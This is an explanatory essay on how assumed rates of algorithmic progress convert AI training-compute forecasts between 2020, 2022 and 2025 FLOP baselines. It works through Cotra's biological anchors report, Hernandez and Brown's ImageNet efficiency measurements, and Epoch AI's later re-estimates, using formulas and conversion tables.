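# How the assumed rate of algorithmic progress converts AI compute forecasts between 2020, 2022 and 2025 baselines

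## How a halving time becomes a conversion factor between base years

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten. Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP according to the research institute Epoch AI, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

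Many forecasts of advanced AI compare a training requirement (the FLOP needed to train a system with a stated capability) with the FLOP a developer could afford in a given year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the requirement. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a requirement depends on which algorithms are assumed. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. For the hypotheses in which developers scale up existing neural networks, her median estimates ran from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. These estimates are in 2020 FLOP, meaning their base year is 2020.

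### What a base year fixes

A FLOP is the same physical operation in any year, so the label "2020" describes the methods, much as "2020 dollars" describes a price level. The phrase "with 2020 algorithms" is open to some interpretation. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, took it to mean that experts in 2020 would have two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute before designing the training run, so a requirement in his 2020 FLOP already includes some adaptation to a larger scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had considered a similar thought experiment, in which an elite team in 2012 receives a large amount of compute, but dropped it because nobody can observe the outcome. They instead imagined scaling up 2012 models with more parameters, more data and some tuning,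 "but nothing more clever than that."

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in algorithms between one base year and a later one. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, defines algorithmic efficiency as reducing the compute needed to train a specific capability. Hernandez and Brown held performance constant because researchers usually report gains in accuracy or game ratings, which are hard to add up because they do not share a unit, and often ignore how much compute the gains required. With performance fixed, only the FLOP count varies. In machine translation, the transformer (the 2017 network design that underlies most current language models) matched the 2014 system Seq2Seq with 61 times fewer FLOP.

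Better training data also lowers the FLOP count, and most measurements cannot separate its effect from that of better algorithms. "Algorithmic progress" in this literature usually covers both. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and acknowledges that its method cannot separate the two effects. The estimate also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning, so a conversion based on it leaves them out too.

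Effective compute expresses the same progress as extra compute in a training run. Davidson defined it as software multiplied by physical compute, where "software" is the efficiency that methods have gained since the base year. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Hernandez and Brown had already done this multiplication. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on their image-recognition task grew 25-fold, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The gains multiply because developers had more FLOP and each FLOP did more work. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, since it applies a gain from one image task to the largest runs in other fields.

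### The formula and the table

Suppose the FLOP needed for a fixed capability halve every h years. Over a gap of t years the requirement halves t / h times. The conversion factor K is then:

K = 2^(t / h)

To restate a requirement in a later year's FLOP, a forecaster divides it by K. Because the base-ten logarithm of 2 is 0.301, the same factor in orders of magnitude is:

log10 K = 0.301 × t / h

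Some sources give a yearly multiple r in place of a halving time, for example "three times a year". In that case K = r^t, and:

log10 K = t × log10(r)

Setting the expressions equal gives h = 0.301 / log10(r), in years. A rate of three times a year is a halving time of about seven and a half months, and four times a year is six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the same conversions. A single measured gain also gives a halving time. The 61-fold saving in machine translation came over three years, and 61 is about 5.9 doublings, so the requirement halved roughly every six months, the figure Hernandez and Brown list.

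Ho and colleagues built the same exponential into a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its quantity of training data D. They replaced N and D with effective quantities:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y0))

Here Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is the reference year, and a and b are the rates at which parameter efficiency and data efficiency improve. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. As a made-up example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

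The table lists the conversion factors between the 2020, 2022 and 2025 base years in OOM, with the equivalent multiples in brackets.

| Halving time | Yearly rate | 2020 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26× | 0.20 (1.6×) | 0.30 (2.0×) | 0.50 (3.2×) |
| 30 months | 1.32× | 0.24 (1.7×) | 0.36 (2.3×) | 0.60 (4.0×) |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.30 (2.0×) | 0.45 (2.8×) | 0.75 (5.7×) |
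| 16 months | 1.68× | 0.45 (2.8×) | 0.68 (4.8×) | 1.13 (13×) |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.90 (8.0×) | 1.35 (23×) | 2.26 (181×) |
| 4 months | 8× | 1.81 (64×) | 2.71 (512×) | 4.52 (about 33,000×) |
| 2 months | 64× | 3.61 (4,096×) | 5.42 (about 262,000×) | 9.03 (about 1.1 billion×) |

If the rate of progress changes, the conversion factors for consecutive periods can be added in OOM. For example, if the halving time was 16 months from 2020 to 2022 and 8 months from 2022 to 2025, the factors are 0.45 and 1.35 OOM, for a total of about 1.8 OOM, or a factor of 64. Davidson's example of ten 2020 FLOP to one 2025 FLOP corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months. The example was only an illustration, since his model assumed a halving time of 30 months, which gives a factor of four.

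The formula also needs specific dates, and "2020 FLOP" does not give a month. A year's ambiguity hardly matters with a 30-month halving time, where it shifts the result by 0.12 OOM, but with an 8-month halving time it shifts the result by 0.45 OOM, nearly a factor of three.

### Which way the numbers move

A requirement shrinks when a forecaster restates it in a later year's FLOP. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In 2025 FLOP, that is 2.5e35 if the requirement halves every 30 months and about 5.5e33 if it halves every 8 months.

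A training run's effective compute is larger when expressed in the FLOP of an earlier base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025, using that year's methods. The run is 1e26 in 2025 FLOP by definition. At an 8-month halving time, it is 181 times as large in 2020 FLOP, about 1.8e28, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much compute to match it.

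The gap between the run and the requirement is about 7.7 OOM in either unit, from 1e26 to 5.5e33 in 2025 FLOP or from 1.8e28 to 1e36 in 2020 FLOP. A forecaster who adjusts both sides, comparing the requirement in 2025 FLOP with the run's effective compute in 2020 FLOP, counts five years of progress twice and makes the system look 2.26 OOM closer than it is.

### How an error in the rate grows

If two forecasters assume halving times h1 and h2, with h2 the longer, their conversions differ by 0.301 × t × (1/h1 − 1/h2) OOM, where t is the gap between base years and all times are in years. For halving times of 8 and 30 months, the difference grows by about 0.33 OOM per year. From 2020 to 2022 it reaches 0.66 OOM, a factor of about 4.6, which is small compared with the seven OOM between Cotra's low and high medians. From 2020 to 2025 it reaches 1.66 OOM, a factor of 45.

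Errors in a short halving time change the conversion factor far more than errors in a long one, because h is in the denominator. Reducing h from 36 months to 30 changes the 2020-to-2025 factor by 0.10 OOM, while reducing it from 4 months to 2 changes the factor by 4.5 OOM.

Long gaps between base years can produce conversion factors that are hard to believe. An Epoch AI essay on software progress, a term it uses because better data contributes so much, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. Its best guess of a tenfold gain each year implies a million-fold difference in efficiency, which the essay describes as hard to reconcile with two designs that look fairly similar. A twofold gain each year would imply only a 64-fold difference. Ho and colleagues had the same problem with their own estimate. Naive extrapolation implied that progress from 2014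 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, but they observed no saving of even 10,000 times in their data. They pointed out that few early researchers would have trained models large enough to reveal one. The estimate is also sensitive to the halving time. A factor of 22,000 over nine years implies a halving time of about 7.5 months, while the 8.4 months of their preferred model would give a factor of roughly 7,400.

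### Restating a past figure and projecting a future one

Forecasters use the rate of algorithmic progress both to restate compute requirements and to project them. Restating converts a requirement published in 2020 FLOP into 2025 FLOP. Both dates are in the past, so the correct factor is a historical fact, though it may be hard to measure. Projecting means assuming that requirements will keep falling at some rate after today, to find the year when a developer can afford the required compute.

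Cotra first estimated the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms, then separately forecast its affordability from algorithmic progress, the price of computation and developers' willingness to spend. Davidson combined these factors by adding the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, in Situational Awareness, uses a simpler projection, with about 0.5 OOM a year from physical compute and another 0.5 from algorithms, continued to 2027.

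An error in the assumed growth rate has a larger effect the longer a projection runs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* includes John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3 times a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3 times. For effective compute as a whole, they assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI estimated 10.7 times. Growth of 12 orders of magnitude (OOM) takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7. Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between those rates (0.36 of 0.47 OOM a year).

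Restating a compute requirement in a later year's FLOP does not change the forecast if the conversion uses the halving time its author already assumed. A forecast made in 2020 with a 30-month halving time already includes a 0.60 OOM fall in requirements by 2025, so writing the requirement in 2025 FLOP only relabels it. The forecast date changes when the forecaster substitutes a different rate for those five years. With an 8-month halving time, the 2025 requirement is 1.66 OOM lower than in the original forecast.

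A good estimate of past algorithmic progress is also only weak evidence about future progress. Davidson tied software progress to research spending, with each doubling of cumulative spending producing about 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so progress slows if spending growth slows. Cotra capped total algorithmic progress at a different level for each of her biological anchors. A forecaster can consistently use an 8-month halving time to convert a 2020 figure to 2025 and a longer one after that.

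### One multiplier for every capability

The conversion formula contains only dates and a rate, so a system that needs 1e24 FLOP gets the same factor as one that needs 1e36. Epoch AI's essay explains this assumption with a graph that has training compute, in OOM, on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. For any given set of methods, capability rises with compute along a line, and a better method moves that line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the saving is the same at every capability level and one multiplier is enough. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with scale and each capability needs its own conversion factor. The essay cites experiments that suggest some important innovations, including the transformer, make the line steeper.

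Ho and colleagues make the same assumption, since the exponentials they use to turn N and D into effective quantities depend only on the date. Hernandez and Brown worried early on that the rate might vary with the level of performance. They measured halving times of 16 months at one accuracy level and 17 months at a higher one, and were surprised by how close these were. But both levels were on the same image-recognition test, and the higher one needed only modest compute by the standards of today's models. A forecaster who converts a requirement of 1e36 FLOP applies a rate that researchers measured on systems more than ten OOM smaller.

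## 2020: Image-classifier evidence and the slow rate in the biological anchors report

Cotra assumed in 2020 that the FLOP needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three and a half years. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the FLOP needed for image classifiers to reach a fixed accuracy had halved every 16 months. She chose slower rates after comparing that figure with older evidence from other branches of computing. A 16-month halving time gives a factor of about 13 for converting between 2020 and 2025 FLOP, while her halving times give factors of roughly 3 to 6.

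### Retraining newer networks to the accuracy of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, with 1.28 million in its training set, on which researchers test image recognition. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, did so well on ImageNet that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet that reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained newer networks from scratch until each matched that score, and counted the FLOP each had used.

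Most of the networks came from open-source code, and Hernandez and Brown largely kept its training settings. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion FLOP per image and 90 passes, or about 9e16 FLOP in total. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 0.39 billion FLOP per image and only 4 passes, or about 2e15 FLOP, which is 44 times less. Their published totals are larger by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ratio. Hernandez and Brown did not train EfficientNet themselves but used figures supplied by its designers.

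Hernandez and Brown measured 16 networks, not six as Cotra described. Six of the 16, starting with AlexNet, held the record for the fewest FLOP at some point, and the 16-month trend runs through those six.

| Network | Year | Passes through the training set | FLOP per image (billions) | Saving against AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
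| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but matched its accuracy after 8 passes through the training data instead of 90. The ShuffleNets did less than a fifth of AlexNet's arithmetic per image and needed 20 or more passes. Some newer networks saved little or nothing. VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more FLOP to match it, and ResNet-50, a 2015 design, needed only 2.2 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The trend therefore describes the network that needed the least compute at each date, and a developer who picked an ordinary one would have saved much less.

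Hernandez and Brown credited the gain to sparser connections, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network to keep training stable), residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers), automated searches for better designs, and choosing a sensible network size for the task. They ran few experiments to separate these causes and relied partly on claims by each network's designers. When they shrank ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy, the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 2.1, so part of the measured progress comes from fitting the network to an easy task.

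### How much error the 16 months can hold

The 44-fold figure depends on several choices, including how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. The length of the period is also unclear. A 44-fold fall over seven years is a halving every 15 months, but one of their tables gives the period as six years, which would mean a halving every 13 months.

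They also changed the learning rate schedule, which controls how much a network's weights change at each training step. Under the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the training data, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for these networks but not for AlexNet. This often made measured efficiency two to four times higher and barely affected final accuracy.

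Other choices pushed the estimate down. Designers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original, which made the 2012 baseline's training compute look lower than it was. The count also ignores gains from lower-precision arithmetic.

Measurement error of this kind does not change the halving time much. If the true gain over seven years was half as large, the halving time would be 19 months, and if it was twice as large, 13 months. These halving times imply algorithmic gains of 0.96 and 1.39 OOM from 2020 to 2025. Errors of this size cannot explain a halving time of two years or more, so the case for Cotra's slower rates has to rest on doubts about whether progress on image classifiers carries over to a transformative model.

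### Results on other tasks

Hernandez and Brown also made a handful of smaller comparisons, and most showed faster progress. In machine translation, besides the 61-fold reduction over Seq2Seq, the transformer matched GNMT, a Google system from a year earlier, with 9 times fewer FLOP, a halving time of about four months. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero used 4.4 times fewer FLOP in total than its predecessor AlphaGo Zero and matched its strength a little over halfway through training, which makes an eightfold reduction in about a year. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system from scratch two months after a public match and reached the same skill with a fifth of the FLOP.

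The Dota result corresponds to a halving time of 25 days. Over five years that would be 73 halvings, or 22 OOM, which is not plausible. Part of the saving also arose because the original system had trained for ten months on a game whose publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown set the Go and Dota results apart because in each, one research group improved on its own recent work, whereas the ImageNet trend reflects many groups over several years.

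Hernandez and Brown listed a 17-month halving time for a harder image target, the accuracy of ResNet-50. This is a looser match for 16 months than it looks, because the tenfold saving over four years that they listed beside it implies a halving time of about 14 months.

A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have taken a much faster rate from the same paper. The translation results concerned language, which was closer than image recognition to the work Cotra had in mind for a transformative model. But they came from two pairs of systems, one and three years apart, while the ImageNet trend came from six record-holders over nearly seven years. Choosing the longer series was reasonable on the evidence of the time, though the translation results gave a reason to suspect that 16 months was too slow.

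### What a fixed, easy target can measure

The ImageNet experiment measures catch-up progress, the fall over time in the FLOP needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Anyone with the code can repeat the count, but the measurement starts only when the capability first appears. AlexNet was more accurate than every earlier system, and the 44-fold figure excludes the progress that made that accuracy possible.

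Hernandez and Brown gave this omission as the main reason their method underestimates algorithmic progress. For example, they imagined scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo. They guessed that this could easily take at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Going back to still older methods would eventually mean a comparison with brute-force search, which would give an astronomical number with little meaning. They suggested that new capabilities might account for a further factor of 100 or more in algorithmic efficiency, and that the FLOP needed for a capability may often fall faster before anyone achieves it than afterwards.

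Converting 2020 FLOP to 2025 FLOP depends on how fast the compute requirement falls for a transformative model, which nobody has yet trained in Cotra's forecast. Progress on a fixed target can be measured only after a model first reaches it, so this method misses any earlier fall. Hernandez and Brown's argument implies that the 16-month figure would be too slow for this earlier period. Cotra also started from the fact that nobody had trained a transformative model, but argued that the figure was too fast.

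The accuracy target was also low. The AlexNet runs took on the order of 1e17 FLOP, while GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 1e23 by Astral Codex Ten's figure. A low target favors networks that learn quickly at the start and understates progress from designs that do better only at higher accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives this as one reason its own estimate, about nine months, was shorter.

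Other considerations favour a slower rate. All the tasks that Hernandez and Brown measured had received heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been large. Other tasks may improve less, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain kinds of reasoning. Private investment in AI startups also rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this growth had probably helped to sustain the rate. A halving time from those years may not hold if funding levels off.

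The size of the saving also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. On the ResNet-50 target, entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while Hernandez and Brown measured a tenfold saving in FLOP. The dollar figure includes cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips. Only the FLOP figure suited Cotra's model, because she forecast the price of compute separately and a conversion factor based on the dollar figure would count the fall in prices twice.

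### Cotra's other sources

In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra wrote that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and that she had done very little research into its trends. Elsewhere in the report she called her forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending "much more tentative and unstable than my hypothesis distributions". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes this remark and criticises her for giving single numbers for these inputs, so that her uncertainty about them did not widen the range of dates. The blogger nostalgebraist, also quoted by Astral Codex Ten, praised her candour but objected that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

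Her halving times cover only what she called incremental progress, meaning steady improvement in network designs and learning methods. She separately considered the chance of a breakthrough that lowers a requirement from impossible to feasible. A conversion that uses her halving times therefore does not account for a breakthrough between the two base years.

Besides the AlexNet result, she cited the trend in linear programming that Hernandez and Brown had reported. The data came from Robert Bixby, who ran successive releases of two commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems (optimisation problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers). With the hardware held fixed, the total solving time halved every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a gain of about 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period.

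The evidence for this long, smooth trend is weaker than it looks. Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, which makes one of the solvers, and had an incentive to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown said that they knew of no related field with more measured algorithmic progress over the period, so progress in solvers is a poor guide to progress in the typical field. However, Bixby stopped each attempt at 30,000 seconds, which understated how long the older solvers would have taken and made the measured speed-up smaller.

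Cotra's third source was Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six domains, including chess, Go, physics simulation and mixed-integer programming. Cotra did not examine it in detail. Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom, and her results were hard to translate into the FLOP needed for a fixed task. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report, who knew the study and judged it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

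Grace herself summarized algorithmic gains as roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. If that proportion refers to the number of doublings, and hardware doubled every two years, then algorithms doubled in efficiency every 24 to 48 months, which is slower than Christiano's range. Grace also advised readers to treat her estimates as optimistic, because fields that make fast progress attract attention and are easier to measure.

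These two sources are not independent. Mixed-integer programming was one of Grace's six domains, and Hernandez and Brown chose it because its progress was the easiest to measure. So Cotra had one direct measurement from machine learning, one from optimisation software, and a second-hand summary of a study that included the same optimisation field.

### Why she lengthened the halving time

Cotra gave two reasons to expect slower progress on a transformative model than on these tasks. The first is that ImageNet accuracy and solver speed are narrow, well-defined targets that large groups of people can optimise for directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so reductions in the compute needed to train one have to come indirectly, for example when a design that lowers the training compute for image classifiers or language models turns out to help.

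Her other reason is that a transformative model may need several abilities that improve separately, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose a training run uses half its FLOP on language and half on motor control. If better methods halve the FLOP needed for language four times but do nothing for motor control, the total falls only to about 53% of the original, which is less than one halving.

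The strength of this second reason depends on how widely new methods apply. Hernandez and Brown thought that most of the techniques behind the 44-fold gain (sparsity, normalisation, residual connections, careful sizing and automated search) were fairly independent of the task. If general methods produce most of the gains, the abilities improve together and the total falls at nearly the same rate as its parts. The first reason also looks weaker when the target is general, because a developer training one large language model for many uses is building something much closer to a transformative model than an image classifier is.

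Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment in whether and how much to shade upward" and expected that many readers would want to change her numbers, some in the other direction. Her reasons support a halving time longer than 16 months but do not establish how much longer. Her two-year value is 1.5 times the ImageNet figure and well within Christiano's range. Three years is at the edge of that range, and three and a half years, which she used for one hypothesis, is beyond it. Hernandez and Brown had given a halving every five years as an example of a rate that would show algorithmic progress had slowed. Cotra's slowest rate is closer to that than to the 16-month rate they measured.

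Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's error largely to this input. It argues that AlexNet-level accuracy was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while frontier AI is a hard task with much more room for improvement. If so, the easy target and the upward adjustment both pushed the estimate toward slower progress.

### The six hypotheses and their conversion factors

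Cotra estimated the 2020 requirement under six hypotheses and gave each its own halving time. The three neural network hypotheses assume that a transformative model performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. They differ in the model's effective horizon, roughly how much experience it needs to learn one useful lesson, which could range from a second to several years. She called this her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the gap of seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon requirements.

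Of the other three anchors, the genome anchor sets the number of learned parameters to about the number of bytes in the human genome. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and the evolution anchor uses the computation of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history.

The table gives her median requirement for each hypothesis, the halving time, and the maximum improvement she allowed by 2100. The remaining columns are conversions that treat the decline as a plain exponential. The last row shows the ImageNet rate for comparison.

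| Hypothesis | Median, 2020 FLOP | Halving time | Maximum improvement | 2020 to 2022 | 2020 to 2025 | Median, 2025 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 0.17 OOM (1.5×) | 0.43 OOM (2.7×) | 3.7e27 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 0.20 OOM (1.6×) | 0.50 OOM (3.2×) | 3.2e30 |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 0.20 OOM (1.6×) | 0.50 OOM (3.2×) | 9.4e32 |
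| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 0.30 OOM (2.0×) | 0.75 OOM (5.7×) | 5.3e33 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 0.30 OOM (2.0×) | 0.75 OOM (5.7×) | 1.8e37 |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 0.30 OOM (2.0×) | 0.75 OOM (5.7×) | 1.8e40 |
| ImageNet rate, unshaded | – | 16 months | – | 0.45 OOM (2.8×) | 1.13 OOM (13×) | – |

Cotra's report has no single factor for converting 2020 FLOP to 2025 FLOP, because hypotheses with larger compute requirements have shorter halving times and more room to improve. The range of their medians therefore narrows from 13 OOM in 2020 to 10 OOM in 2100. To restate Cotra's overall distribution, a forecaster has to convert each hypothesis separately and then combine them, because one average factor would move the low end too far and the high end too little.

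The choice of rate hardly matters for the 2022 base year, where her factors run from 1.5 to 2.0 and the unshaded rate gives 2.8. By 2025 the unshaded factor is 2.4 times larger than hers for the hypotheses with a two-year halving time and 5 times larger for the lifetime anchor. These differences are still small compared with the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, but her model included a probability distribution only for the hypotheses, not for the rate.

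Cotra's spreadsheet template for readers starts its projection in 2025. In a separate row, users enter how many OOM the requirement has moved by then relative to the distribution they supply. If that distribution is in 2020 FLOP and the row is left at zero, the 2020 requirement carries over to 2025 unchanged, and the projection omits 0.43 to 0.75 OOM of progress at Cotra's own rates.

### The ceilings and the shape of the decline

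The limits on total improvement are stricter than the halving times suggest. Cotra allowed 2 OOM in 80 years for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. The 44-fold gain on ImageNet was 1.64 OOM in less than seven years, and the transformer's 61-fold saving in translation, 1.79 OOM in three years, would have used up nearly all of her limit. The linear programming trend she cited amounts to about 5.8 OOM over 21 years, more than she allowed any hypothesis, including the evolution anchor.

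There is still a good argument for some ceiling, because the compute needed for a fixed task cannot keep falling forever. On ImageNet, EfficientNet's 44-fold reduction in training compute combines a factor of 22 from fewer passes through the training set with a factor of 2 from less arithmetic per image, so fewer passes account for about four-fifths of the reduction when measured in OOM. The number of passes had already fallen from 90 to 4, so any further reduction of that kind has to come from the remaining 4. A transformative task would presumably leave more room for savings than a 2012 image benchmark, but the ImageNet data cannot show how much more.

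Cotra's 2100 medians suggest that she expected reductions in compute requirements to reach their ceilings by then. In five of the six hypotheses, the median falls by the maximum allowed amount between 2020 and 2100. The evolution anchor, for instance, falls from 1e41 to 1e36. The exception is the short-horizon hypothesis, where she gave 3e29 and a full 2 OOM reduction would give 1e29, a gap that rounding could explain. These figures fit either an exponential decline that stops at the ceiling or a curve that flattens gradually and reaches it by 2100.

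One such curve starts at the stated halving time and slows as the room runs out. With M as the maximum improvement in OOM, h as the halving time in years and t as the years since 2020, the improvement is:

G(t) = M × (1 − e^(−0.301 t / (h × M)))

For 2025, the flattening curve gives between 0.39 and 0.70 OOM, and the plain exponential gives between 0.43 and 0.75. The largest difference for any hypothesis is 0.09 OOM, a factor of about 1.2, so the shape of the decline can be ignored when converting to a 2025 base year. The shape does matter in a long projection. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, the plain exponential reaches its 3 OOM ceiling in 2040, when the flattening curve has reached only 1.9 OOM.

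On the plain exponential, every hypothesis reaches its ceiling between about 2040 and 2053. Cotra's model gave a 50% probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by about 2052, the date cited in *examining evolution as an upper bound for agi timelines*. By then, algorithmic progress would have stopped in every hypothesis except the evolution anchor. For dates that late, the total contribution from algorithms depends on the ceilings, and the halving times affect only how early it arrives.

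## 2021–2022: Faster rates from re-measured vision data and revised timelines

In December 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI re-measured algorithmic progress on ImageNet, the benchmark behind the 16-month figure. Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimates a halving time of about nine months. By then, Cotra had shortened her forecast without replacing her halving times, and other forecasters had proposed shorter ones.

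### A rate fitted to 124 published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu used the published accuracies of 124 image classifiers, with at most three from any one paper, whereas Hernandez and Brown had trained networks themselves. They estimated each network's training compute from its design, the size of its training set and the number of passes over that set. They left out re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported results unreliable. They also left out networks that came from automated design searches, which Hernandez and Brown had counted among the sources of the gain they measured.

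They then fitted a model based on scaling laws:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α1 + α_Year × (Year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β1 + β_Year × (Year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is the share of test images for which the network's top guess is right, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, with compute and data as multiples of AlexNet's. Doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to C, and each passing year adds α_Year. The halving time is the number of years that add as much as one doubling:

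h = ln 2 × α_compute / α_Year

The fitted values, 0.154 and 0.159, give 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to resampled versions of the data, which gave a mean of 8.95 months and a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

The paper also gives the rate as a 101% expansion of effective compute per year. This means growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year, not a doubling, because the percentage is a ratio of coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The model also allows for better use of data, but the gain from it was small and not statistically significant. The nine-month doubling time therefore describes compute alone, which suits a conversion between FLOP baselines.

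The interval is wide because 124 networks, most of them recent, are too few to determine the model's parameters precisely. In 2% to 5% of the refits, the best-fitting values were very different from those in the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too little data for a more flexible model, and they warned against treating that assumption as evidence that the pace was constant. Using the nine-month figure for 2020 to 2022 applies an average over about a decade to two particular years.

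### Why the same benchmark gave a faster rate

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference mainly to AlexNet's low accuracy, which old designs can soon reach with more compute. Their model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target accuracy of 60% (close to AlexNet's 63%), 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%.

The halving time collapses at the 88% target because the model caps accuracy at σ(D), however much compute a developer adds. With AlexNet's training set and 2012 methods, σ(D) is about 86%, so no finite amount of compute would bring a 2012 network to 88%. The halving times span a factor of ten, which Astral Codex Ten uses to contrast easy and hard tasks, but nearly all of that range comes from the 88% target. The halving time there would imply a conversion factor of almost 11 OOM between 2020 and 2022. For targets from 60% to 84%, the halving time changes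 by less than a third.

The easy accuracy target also cannot explain most of the gap with Hernandez and Brown, because at nearly the same accuracy the fitted model gives 7.7 months, while the retrained networks gave 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is progress in software that makes chips run faster, such as Nvidia's libraries for standard neural network operations. A retrained copy of an old network benefits from today's libraries, so a comparison of retrained networks misses that progress. This explanation is weaker for comparisons of FLOP counts than for comparisons of cost or running time, because a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

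Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the difference in method. Hernandez and Brown counted FLOP directly. Erdil and Besiroglu used a fitted curve to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed, and cautioned that the curve might not hold far outside the data. Neither method is clearly better for converting a compute requirement. Epoch AI notes in its summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper that their interval includes 16 months, so the two results do not contradict each other.

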